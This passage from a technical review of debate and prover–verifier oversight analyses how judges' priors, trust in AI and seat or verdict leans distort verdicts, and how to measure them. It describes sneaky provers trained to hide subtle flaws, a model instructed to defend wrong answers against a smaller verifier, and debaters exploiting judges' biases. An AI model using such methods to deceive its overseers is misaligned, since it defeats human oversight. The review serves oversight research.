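If the debate and the judge's first answer add separately to the log-odds of the final verdict, then for each row, half the sum of the two log-odds is the debate's margin and half the difference is the pull of the first answer. The pull is 0.8 for judges with low confidence and 1.3 for those with strong confidence, as expected from a prior. But the margin also falls, from 1.2 to 0.6. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, because confident judges would give less weight to arguments against their first answer.

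There are other possible explanations. Claims that leave people confidently wrong may also be harder to debate, and judging from the figures, only about 60 debates began with low confidence. Judges also changed their minds often in consultancy, which suggests they weren't extremely stubborn. When a consultant argued for the truth, 75% of judges whose first answer was wrong ended up right. When a consultant argued for a falsehood, 51% of judges whose first answer was right ended up wrong. In debates, judges abandoned right answers only 12% to 20% of the time, depending on their confidence. Having an opponent evidently did more to stop judges from abandoning right answers than to correct wrong answers they held firmly.

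Rahman and colleagues also gave model judges personas built from the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. After debates in which the debaters knew these details, the models were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people. But the personas didn't make the models judge more like the people they were based on. After debates, a model's verdict matched the person's 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges with accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1% would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. In this experiment, a model with a persona was therefore a poor substitute for a person with a prior belief.

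### Checking an answer from a trusted system

A judge with no opinion about a question may still have a strong opinion about the AI system that answered it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then saw GPT-4's answer, revised their probabilities, spent about 20 minutes researching online and revised them again. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

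Someone who knows nothing about surgery has good reason to trust a system with this record. A 75% chance of being right corresponds to log-odds of 1.1 in favour of its answer. But on each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, that prior is an answer pull of 1.1 toward a false answer. As with the judge who favours familiar answers, a shortcut that works well on average still favours the wrong answer on some questions.

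The research was supposed to catch these errors, but participants on average became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing it, even when the answer was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. A person who weighed evidence correctly would sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, for example after an unlucky search. But the log-odds they gave to wrong answers should fall on average over many questions, because evidence favours the truth on average. The rise therefore suggests a bias in how participants searched or weighed what they found. However, only 12 answers were wrong, so a few questions with misleading evidence online could have had a large effect.

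The participants' explanations suggest one cause. Many took the absence of contradictory evidence as confirmation. One participant, who had become more confident in a wrong answer, wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding no objection to an answer is good evidence for it only if the search would have found one if the answer were wrong. Half of the participants had received research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. But experts thought that only 39% of the questions written for the 12 wrong answers would help a non-expert find the right answer.

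These research questions didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Participants who copied GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either could alone. On its factual questions, people were right more often when they exchanged fewer messages with the model. They may have been answering what they knew and deferring to the model on everything else. This strategy raises scores without finding any of the model's mistakes, so it would stop being useful as oversight once the model knew more than the person about everything.

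Recchia and colleagues did not test a multi-turn debate, so their results don't show that debate fails against this kind of trust. The closest they came was a preliminary experiment with 192 people, a weaker model and one argument for each answer. People who only chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also read the two arguments and 75% for the model alone. Reading both arguments may have helped people a little, but it didn't make them more accurate than the model.

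The same trust could affect a full debate. If both debaters are copies of a system with a good reputation, the judge may try to guess which answer the system would give on its own and favour that one. Researchers who assign one debater a false answer at random can't easily observe this effect, because neither answer is presented as the system's own.

### Beliefs that people hold and beliefs given to models

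In the October 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, people first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, one true and one false. The false one fitted the false general belief. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for instance, would tend to accept the false statement that the United States only funded research into them in the 1970s, and reject the true statement that it banned their flights. After reading a debate about the specific statements, people chose between them again.

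The researchers also instructed model judges to hold the true or the false general belief. The table compares 92 people with Claude Sonnet 4.

| Judges | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People with the true general belief | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| People with the false general belief | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told to hold the true belief | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told to hold the false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% |

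If the general belief were a fixed prior and both groups weighed the debate the same way, the log-odds gap between them would stay the same. The gap narrowed from 1.9 to 1.1 for people but widened from 4.3 to 5.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the question after the debate concerned a different part of the same topic, the model's gap widened from 3.8 to 6.1. People behaved as if the debate had weakened their prior, while the model moved further toward the belief it had been given, as a motivated reasoner would.

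Each human group had fewer than fifty members, and only their combined improvement was statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's movement toward the assigned belief was statistically significant only in the test with a different question.

The comparison also doesn't isolate a difference between human and artificial judges. The people's beliefs were their own and fairly weak, with an average confidence of 58 out of 100 before the debate. The model's belief came from an instruction to answer from a certain point of view, which allowed it to change its mind for good reasons. The debaters had to argue in line with the general statements, so the debate made it clearer which answer suited the model's role. The model may have become better at playing that role without misjudging any evidence.

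Other models behaved differently. When told to hold the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The claim in the paper's title, that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate, is true of most but not all of the models tested.

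A single consultant had a different effect from a debate. People who heard only a consultant became no more accurate, but their confidence rose from 57 to 73, similar to the rise Recchia and colleagues found. Claude Sonnet 4 moved toward the consultant's position whichever belief it was assigned. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one. This shows that an argument could move it away from its assigned belief, at least when nobody was arguing the other side.

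The human results are more encouraging about accuracy than about debaters' incentives. After a debate, people with the false general belief were still right only 44% of the time, and the confident but mistaken judges in the COVID-19 experiment only 33% of the time. A debater who knew it was facing such a judge would do better by defending the falsehood. But average accuracy over all judges was 57.6% in the October experiment, so debaters who didn't know what the judge believed would still have done better by being honest.

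### Panels of judges who disagree

If judges are wrong in different directions, their errors might cancel out in a panel. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists "idiosyncratic priors" among the sources of systematic error in human supervision. It asks whether developers can reduce such errors by pooling several people's judgments, giving more weight to confident ones, or letting people discuss a case first.

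Suppose *m* is 1, and some judges have a pull of 2 toward the false answer while the others have a pull of 2 toward the true one. A judge pulled toward the false answer is right 27% of the time, and a judge pulled toward the true answer is right 95% of the time. Three judges vote independently.

| Panel | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Three lean toward the truth | 99% |
| Two lean toward the truth, one toward the falsehood | 93% |
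| One leans toward the truth, two toward the falsehood | 45% |
| Three lean toward the falsehood | 18% |

If judges are equally likely to lean toward the right or the wrong answer, a random panel of three is right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 61% for a single random judge. Large panels do much better because the debate pushes every judge equally toward the truth. A very large panel is almost always right if at least 34% of its members already lean toward the right answer. If fewer do, the bias shared by most of the judges outweighs the effect of the debate, so the panel is almost always wrong, and adding judges makes it worse.

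Carro and colleagues' human data roughly resemble the middle of this table. The researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and took each group's majority vote. After the debate, groups in which most members held the true general belief were right 83% of the time, while those in which most held the false one were right 42% of the time.

Across all groups, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Much of this 19-point gain came from the individual judges, whose accuracy rose by 13 points. The rest came from voting, which tends to make a group less accurate than its members when they are right less than half the time and more accurate when they are right more than half the time. Weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%, only two more correct groups out of 72.

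Discussion is another way to combine judgments, but it can destroy the independence that makes voting useful. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges with the true belief were right 97.1% of the time after the debate, and those with the false belief were right 3.9% of the time. After the judges discussed the case with each other, the figures were 84.7% and 15.3%. The average stayed at about 50%, because the judges had mostly moved toward whatever the majority of their panel believed rather than overcoming their priors. When the rules required a consensus, 53.8% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority.

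Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas. The researchers varied models and personas together, so they can't tell which mattered. When people discussed a debate in small groups, their confidence rose from 66 to 71, but their accuracy didn't improve.

Judges with opposed opinions can still make the same errors. If mainstream judges and sceptics in the COVID-19 experiment had disagreed about every claim, their accuracies before the debates would have added up to 100%. They added up to 126%, so the two groups must have agreed on many claims, and they probably shared some mistakes. A debater who could choose what to argue before a mixed panel would have reason to look for mistakes that both groups make.

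## Prover–verifier games, where there is no opponent to swap with

The verifier in a prover–verifier game hears one prover defend one solution, and it can err by rejecting a correct solution or accepting a wrong one. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier ideals of completeness and soundness to written solutions. A complete verifier accepts a helpful prover's solutions, which must all be correct, and a sound verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Soundness is harder to achieve because a single convincing proof of a false claim breaks it, whereas completeness needs only one good proof of a true claim.

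Real verifiers sometimes reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones, so researchers measure the share of each kind that a verifier accepts.

### A lean toward "correct"

The position term *b* has no place in this game, but a verifier can still favor one verdict. Let *u* be the log-odds that it accepts a correct solution on its content alone, and let ℓ be its verdict lean, the amount it adds to every solution. The log-odds of acceptance are then

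correct solution: *u* + ℓ
wrong solution: *u* − *m* + *δ* + ℓ

Here *m* is how much better the correct solution scores on its content, and *δ* is the answer pull toward the wrong one. Subtracting one line from the other cancels the lean and leaves *m* − *δ*, as in debate.

Suppose *u* is 2, *m* is 4 and there is no answer pull. Without a lean, the verifier accepts 88% of correct solutions and 12% of wrong ones. A lean of 1 raises these rates to 95% and 27%, so completeness improves and soundness gets worse. A prover's best argument stays the same, because the lean adds the same amount to every argument's score. The lean can weaken a prover's incentive to be correct but never reverses it, and the same is true of the opposite lean that an always-attacking critic creates.

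As with a lean toward the Pro side, accuracy can rise even as accepted claims become less reliable. If 90% of the claims are true, a lean of 1 raises accuracy from 88% to 93% but doubles the share of accepted claims that are false, from 1.5% to 3%.

The prover's advocacy can bias the judge in its favor. Elasky and colleagues found that when a proposer defended its solution with no critic present, judges agreed with it more often, whether or not the solution was correct.

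A designer who knows the size of a verifier's lean can cancel it by moving the acceptance threshold by the same amount. Training doesn't necessarily set this threshold correctly. Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones for the same problem, and adding a constant to all the scores for one problem doesn't affect such comparisons. They therefore added a penalty that keeps scores near zero. Without it, the constant could differ between problems, making a single threshold too strict for some and too lenient for others.

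### A falsehood that outscores the truth

Suppose the verifier has an answer pull of 5 toward one wrong solution, so that solution scores 3 while the correct one scores 2. The table shows the effect of the designer raising the threshold.

| Threshold | Correct solution accepted | Ordinary wrong solution accepted | Favored wrong solution accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 95% |
| 1 | 73% | 5% | 88% |
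| 3 | 27% | 1% | 50% |
| 6 | 2% | 0.03% | 5% |

At every threshold, the verifier accepts the favored wrong solution more often than the correct one. The designer can exclude the wrong solution only by rejecting almost everything. If *δ* were smaller, say 3, the wrong solution would score 1, and the verifier would accept the correct one more often at every threshold. The verifier stops being useful on this problem when *δ* exceeds *m*, which is also when honest debate stops being an equilibrium.

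In one version of their training, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, whether or not its solutions were correct, and ended each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Truth-independent verifier errors can't explain this drop, because they would have raised the scores of correct solutions as much as those of wrong ones. The prover seems to have found wrong solutions that outscored the correct ones it could write.

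### One speaker, one claim

In debate, swapping the seats gives two verdicts on the same pair of arguments, and comparing them separates *b* from *m* − *δ*. In a prover–verifier game, the verifier gives a single proof one score, which combines the quality of the proof, the lean and any answer pull. Swapping can't separate these because there is no second side.

Reversing the claim doesn't help much either. In the example from Anil and colleagues, a pair of coordinates can prove that an image contains a blue plus sign, but not that it lacks one. Likewise, proving that the answer to a problem is not 17 takes a different kind of argument from proving that it is, so a difference between the two proofs' scores could have many causes.

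The nearest substitute for a swap is a matched pair of solutions. A researcher writes a wrong solution with the same length, layout and tone as a correct one, for example by changing one step and carrying the error through to the answer. The verifier scores each separately. Subtracting one score from the other removes the lean and any preference for style, leaving *m* − *δ* for that pair. Unlike a swap, this method requires knowing which solution is correct. It also tests only the wrong solutions that researchers think to write, so they train a second prover to search for more.

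### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues used one language model as both provers. In its helpful role, the model was rewarded for convincing solutions that were correct, and in its sneaky role, for convincing solutions that were wrong. The sneaky prover was instructed to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and to keep the explanation otherwise as detailed and coherent as possible. The problems were grade-school mathematics with known answers. Pretraining the main verifier took about a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the prover.

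Each round began by training a fresh verifier on labelled solutions from the provers of earlier rounds. The provers then trained against it. Early sneaky solutions could be absurd, such as one where the prover answered a question about unsold lemonade by speculating about the meaning of the word "lemonade" and still received a high score. In a later one, the prover correctly added the areas of three rooms to get 1,150 square feet, but then divided by 400 and got 3.25 gallons of paint instead of 2.875, so the painters had to buy four gallons instead of three.

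As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that scored as well as correct ones. Kirchner and colleagues also attacked the verifiers with sneaky provers trained separately on three different rewards. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Two of the three kept working against the smaller verifier until the last of the five rounds. This is good evidence that training on misleading proofs removes some answer pulls. However, Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks are far from complete and that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover.

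A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. This may be because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause.

They also asked people to judge solutions within 45 seconds. Over successive training rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately, although the sneaky-prover result comes from a pilot with design flaws. If that result holds, people share some of the small verifier's errors, and the training that makes a verifier more robust also produces a model better at deceiving people.

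### When the verifier learns the author

Training a verifier on solutions from two provers can introduce a new error. The helpful prover writes most of the correct solutions and the sneaky prover writes most of the wrong ones, so if their styles differ, the verifier can score well by recognizing which prover wrote a solution. Suppose 95% of helpful solutions are correct and 95% of sneaky ones are wrong. A verifier that uses only style will then be 95% accurate in training, but it will accept any wrong solution written in the helpful prover's style.

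Kirchner and colleagues tested for this by training a very small model to tell the provers apart. It succeeded almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than guessing in the last. With a different reward, which put being correct or incorrect ahead of being convincing, the provers remained easy to tell apart, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the difference in style caused this failure. Because the reward changed too, the comparison is only suggestive, but it shows why the proofs of true and false claims should match in style.

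### The decoupled game

Training one prover to be both correct and easy to check can make it less accurate. In the 2024 experiment, the helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. In February 2026, Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by having a fixed solver find the answers and the faithful and sneaky translators described earlier write the proofs. They also redefined completeness so that the verifier must accept the faithful translator's proof whenever the answer is correct, but the solver doesn't have to be correct every time.

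They study a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first, knowing that the translators will respond as well as they can. They prove that the players are in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. The main idea is that if the verifier accepted some wrong proof, the sneaky translator would switch to it and the verifier would lose reward, so the players would not be in equilibrium.

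The theorem assumes that the true answers are known, since the verifier's and the sneaky translator's rewards depend on them. It also assumes that the translators can find any proof that would increase their reward, and that the available verifiers include a perfect one. Together these assumptions rule out a lasting answer pull. The theorem gives no guarantee if a verifier makes an error that training can't remove or that no sneaky translator finds.

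Kim and Lee tested the game with small models on 1,024 grade-school problems. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for an ordinary prover trained similarly to the 2024 one. The ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof. The first two figures are close mostly because the translator copied the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so their closeness is little evidence of soundness. Since the solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, the faithful translator often wrote proofs of wrong answers, all of which the verifier had to reject.

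The sneaky translator needed more steps to succeed in the second round than in the first, so the verifier probably became more robust. But Kim and Lee ran only two rounds, did not report the two acceptance rates and did not test whether people found the proofs easier to check.

### Checks that a prover can't steer

In both experiments, the prover sends one message. *Neural Interactive Proofs* argues that this protocol has important theoretical limitations, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting the verifier ask questions. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when questions can guarantee soundness even if the verifier is a person who makes mistakes.

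One of their examples is a claim about the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers). The person multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones, which avoids redoing the full multiplication. If the product is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. The prover can't prepare for this check because the person draws the list after the prover states the product.

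If the person and the prover are as reliable as Zhang and colleagues assume, five such checks accept a false claim at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91% of the time. Ten equally reliable checks would lower these bounds to 0.1% and 83%. Adding checks therefore trades completeness for soundness, as raising a threshold does, but here the bound on false acceptance holds for every false claim and every prover strategy. The method works only for tasks that have checks with a known chance of catching any error, and an ordinary model verifier has no such guarantee.

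### What model verifiers accept

Zhang and colleagues also analysed conversations in which one model (the prover) defended its answer while another (the verifier) questioned it. They took most of these conversations from *Trust but Verify* (2026). GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is harder. The table shows how often the prover kept its first answer after questioning and the verifier accepted it.

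| Questions | Prover | Verifier | True answers accepted | False answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 14.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 54.2% | 4.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 32.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 36.9% |

With Haiku as the verifier, the log-odds gap between true and false answers fell from 2.4 on the first set to −0.35 on the second, harder set. Changing the acceptance threshold would not restore it. The negative gap could be due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that Haiku's acceptance carried no useful information about which answers to the harder questions were true. *Trust but Verify* attributes this to the verifier's lack of knowledge. That would mean a small *m*, but a pull toward plausible wrong answers would produce the same result.

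In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues added a stress test. They gave Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer to each GPQA question and instructed it to defend a wrong one for up to 12 rounds. They didn't tell Haiku 4.5, the smaller verifier, about the deception. In the naive version, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). In the strategic version, they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defense, and Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs (9.1%). The difference was not statistically significant.

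Haiku therefore accepted a smaller share of deliberate lies than of Sonnet's honest mistakes on the same questions (7 of 47). The numbers are small, but one plausible reason for the difference is that the lies covered every question, including those where Haiku could easily see the error, while honest mistakes tend to occur on hard questions that may mislead both models.

Zhang and colleagues warn that their test covers two specified strategies and doesn't bound what an adaptive prover could achieve. Neither prover had trained against the verifier. Each version ran only once per question, so it is unknown whether Haiku would accept the same wrong answers again. If it did, a prover free to choose its questions could win almost every time with the same arguments that won 9.1% of the time on average.

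### Instructions to the judge

When developers can't retrain a verifier, they can still change its instructions. Elasky and colleagues tested this on programming problems. The four clauses of their original instructions told the judge to work through an example, treat the proposer's defense as biased, reject a program only if it could name an input on which the program fails, and lean toward "correct" when in doubt. They removed all four clauses and had two judges decide the same cases again. The table gives macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts equally.

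| What the judge read | Smaller judge (Qwen3.5-35B) | Larger judge (Qwen3.5-122B) |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 → 0.746 | 0.801 → 0.788 |
| Solution and proposer's defense | 0.692 → 0.774 | 0.805 → 0.820 |
| Solution and critic's opening | 0.846 → 0.847 | 0.847 → 0.846 |
| Full debate | 0.833 → 0.847 | 0.837 → 0.839 |

The clauses made a large difference only when the smaller judge heard from just one side. For this judge, removing them cut the measured benefit of debate over an unopposed defense from 14 points to 7, so about half of the original benefit came from instructions that biased the comparison in debate's favor.

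Elasky and colleagues think the clauses made the smaller judge overrule correct solutions, but their other results suggest the opposite. Under the original instructions, this judge tended to accept too many wrong solutions, as one might expect from the last two clauses. When the critic's opening was added, the judge accepted wrong solutions 35 points less often and correct ones 2 points more often. A change in lean would have moved both rates in the same direction, so the critic must have helped the judge tell right from wrong. Because the researchers removed all four clauses together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of "lean toward correct when in doubt."

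The effect also depends on the model. Removing the clauses lowered gpt-oss-20B's score from 0.792 to 0.723 when it judged from the solution alone. Part of the drop may come from formatting, because this judge also returned more verdicts that the software couldn't read. A change in instructions that corrects one judge's lean may therefore make another judge worse, so developers need to measure both acceptance rates again for each new judge.

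## How to measure whether errors depend on which answer is true

The two judges introduced earlier both score 70%, so accuracy can't tell them apart. The noisy judge has a 30% chance of error at every reading, while the fixed judge always gets the same 30 questions in 100 wrong. Having each judge read every debate nine times separates them, because a majority vote raises the noisy judge's accuracy to 90% and leaves the fixed judge's at 70%. The difference is visible even without checking the answers, since the noisy judge's nine votes all agree on only about 4 questions in 100, while the fixed judge's agree on every question.

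Panels of different models resemble the fixed judge. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. Each model disagreed with the human majority on 28% to 36% of items. If their errors had been independent, apart from some items being harder than others, the panel's majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of the 51 may be ambiguous sentences on which the human majority is doubtful. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected with independent errors.

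Four steps can show which errors a given judge makes. They need questions with known answers.

### Step 1: Repeat the same judgment

An experimenter can estimate the noise on a question by showing the judge the same transcript several times and measuring the share of verdicts that go against the majority. *The Coin Flip Judge?* did this 50 times per question with model judges that gave scores. The paper attributes 44.7% of the variation in scores to rereading and the other 55.3% to real differences in quality. The second figure is too high, because it would also include any bias that recurs at every reading.

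People remember a debate they have judged, so researchers usually have to ask different people and treat their differences of opinion as noise. Khan and colleagues collected four to eight human judgments per question in each format and tried several ways of pooling them. A single judge was right in 88% of debates. Weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%, and it was highest with six votes. If each person had an independent 12% chance of error on every question, a simple majority of six would be right about 99% of the time. So there can't have been many questions on which most people made the same mistake. But the test had only 47 questions, so one wrong majority lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

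In the same study, voting removed only 19% of a model judge's errors. The contrast probably exaggerates the difference between people and models, because the model reread the same transcript, while the human votes on a question could come from different debates. Khan and colleagues leave open whether pooling corrected the judges' mistakes or averaged out the honest debater's bad performances. To find out, one could have six people read the same transcript and six others each read a transcript of a different debate on the same question.

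The later steps also need the noise estimate, because some verdicts will change by chance whenever the researcher changes something else. If rereading alone changes a share *r* of verdicts and a bias alone would change a share *q*, the observed share of changes is

*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*r*

since a verdict that changes for both reasons changes back. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) subtracts *r* from this to get the excess over chance, which is *q*(1 − 2*r*). For the figures from *JEV versus LLMs* given earlier (1.4% from rereading and 8.8% from exchanging the order), the excess is 7.4 points, and the order alone would have changed about 7.6% of verdicts.

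### Step 2: Put the true answer in both seats

On every question, and not just over the whole set as in the detective-story experiment, the true answer should have each seat equally often.

With both orders in hand, the reversed verdicts are enough to estimate *b*. Count the pairs on which the judge chose the second seat both times and the pairs on which it chose the first seat both times. If the noise in the two readings is independent, the ratio of the counts is

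e^(*m* − *δ* + *b*) / e^(*m* − *δ* − *b*) = e^(2*b*)

where *b* is the bonus for the second seat. The margin and the answer pull cancel, so easy and hard questions can go into the same count, and nobody needs to know which answers are true. The table applies this to the judges of text summaries that Zhang and colleagues studied in *BayesJudge*. Its last column repeats the estimates from their full statistical model.

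| Judge | First seat both times | Second seat both times | *b* from the counts | *b* from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 3.3 | 4.7 |

The shortcut agrees well with the full model except for Claude Haiku 4.5, where it depends on a single pair.

These counts average over true and false answers, so they can't show whether a seat helps false answers more. Measuring that requires the third presentation described earlier, in which the judge scores each side's case in a separate session. Suppose the true answer wins 80% of the time from the favoured seat and 45% from the other. In log-odds these are 1.39 and −0.20, so the average *b* is 0.79 and the true answer leads by 0.59 on average. If it leads by 1.10 in the separate scores, the seats have reduced its lead by about 0.5.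 The favoured seat would then add 0.3 to the true answer's log-odds and 1.3 to the false one's. A gap like this is only a warning sign, because a judge who can't compare the two cases side by side may also weigh the arguments differently.

### Step 3: Give each style to both sides

For each feature the judge might respond to, such as length or jargon, the researcher needs three versions of the debate: a plain one, one where the true side has the feature, and one where the false side has it. Suppose the true answer wins 65% of the plain debates, 73% when its own defender uses jargon, and 45% when the opponent does. Jargon adds 0.38 to the log-odds of the true answer and 0.82 to those of the false one. If the judge simply favored jargon, it would help both answers equally. The false answer instead gains an extra 0.44, which affects debaters in the same way as an answer pull.

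*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* assigned its four styles in this way, but its main analysis doesn't test for such a difference. It models the log-odds of choosing side A as α + β*X*, where *X* is 1 if side A has the style, −1 if side B has it and 0 if neither does. The coefficient β measures how much a style helps whichever side uses it. Testing whether it helps the false side more would require another term for styles used by that side, and probably more judges than the 72 who judged plain debates.

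When a researcher inserts a fallacy into a sound response, the verdict should change, and a judge that keeps its original verdict has made an error. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* estimates that judges missed between 1 and 12 of every 100 such flaws beyond what chance explains, depending on the judge.

### Step 4: Examine the errors that remain

On some questions, the false answer will still win most readings from both seats, even with no advantage from style. On these questions *m* − *δ* is negative, either because the judge has an answer pull or because the true side argued badly.

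Using stronger debaters on both sides can help show whether a judge's errors come from weak arguments or from a bias toward the false answer. If the judge's log-odds for the true answer rise from −0.8 to 0.7, weak arguments were at least part of the problem, though the judge may still have a bias that the better evidence outweighed. If the log-odds stay at −0.8 with several stronger pairs, bias is more likely.

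The other way is to give the transcript to an expert and ask which answer it supports. If the expert can't find a good case for the true answer, the debater was at fault. Otherwise, the judge failed to use the case that was there. Experts should have to cite the passages that decide the question, because someone who knows the answer can easily credit the true side with arguments its debater never made.

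Asking the judge the question without a debate also helps. With no arguments, *m* is zero, so any lean comes from what the judge already believed. This check is easy to run, but it misses a lean that begins only when the judge hears a well-presented false argument.

Khan and colleagues did this kind of reading. Their human judges gave 953 verdicts and got 161 wrong (12% of debate verdicts and 22% of consultancy verdicts). For each wrong verdict, the researchers compared the transcript and the judge's explanation with the original story. One verdict could have several causes.

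| Cause | Share of wrong debate verdicts |
|---|---|
| The correct debater chose poor evidence | 67% |
| The correct debater didn't respond adequately to the opponent | 26% |
| The correct answer was hard to show with quotations | 26% |
| The judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |
| The judge relied on mistaken intuition or prior beliefs | 5% |

Most of these errors came from a small *m*, which better debaters could raise. Often the story contained a quotation that would have settled the question, and the correct debater didn't use it. Few errors came from anything like an answer pull. Errors of that kind would probably be more common on questions about medicine or politics, because few people have firm beliefs about the plot of an unfamiliar science-fiction story.

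The researchers also had no comparison group, because they analysed only the wrong verdicts. If the correct debater chose poor evidence in 60% of the debates it won, poor evidence would explain very little. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem in their review of programming debates by drawing about 20 questions from each of four outcomes: correct programs the judge accepted, correct programs it rejected, wrong programs it accepted, and wrong programs it rejected.

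Judges' explanations for correct verdicts need checking too, since a judge can be right by luck. In *Tampered ML*, when a judge was right in only one of the two orders, a separate model compared the judge's explanation with a description of the planted flaw. The more capable judges had identified the flaw in more than 86% of these cases, so most of these correct verdicts were not guesses.

### Sensitivity and criterion

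When a judge accepts or rejects single claims, signal detection theory separates its ability to tell true from false from its readiness to say "correct". The theory assumes that each claim gives the judge some amount of evidence, on average more for true claims than for false ones, and that the judge accepts every claim above a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas. With *H* as the share of true claims the judge accepts and *F* as the share of false claims it accepts,

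*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
*c* = −½(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

The function *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84.1% becomes 1. A positive *c* means the judge is reluctant to accept. In the earlier model of a verifier, *d*′ corresponds to *m* − *δ*, and *c* is the verdict lean with its sign reversed.

In the table, half of the claims are true.

| Judge | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy | *d*′ | *c* | Matthews correlation |
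|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84% | 2.0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Lenient | 97.7% | 50.0% | 74% | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.54 |
| Strict | 50.0% | 2.3% | 74% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.54 |
| Less able | 73.9% | 26.1% | 74% | 1.3 | 0 | 0.48 |

The lenient, strict and less able judges all have an accuracy of 74%. Moving the threshold would raise the lenient and strict judges to 84%, but any move would lower the less able judge's accuracy. The same calculation works for a debate if you replace "accepts" with "chooses the first speaker". In that case, *c* measures the seat bias.

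The formulas need rates, and error counts can mislead. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60–65% of the errors of its three best small judges were acceptances of wrong answers, and interprets this as a bias toward accepting. But an unbiased judge would produce the same pattern if most of the answers it judged were wrong. The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for true and false claims. If it doesn't, a shift in the judge's threshold can look like a change in sensitivity. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends collecting confidence ratings, because each confidence level acts as an additional threshold, and researchers can use the ratings to estimate how much the evidence varies for each type of claim.

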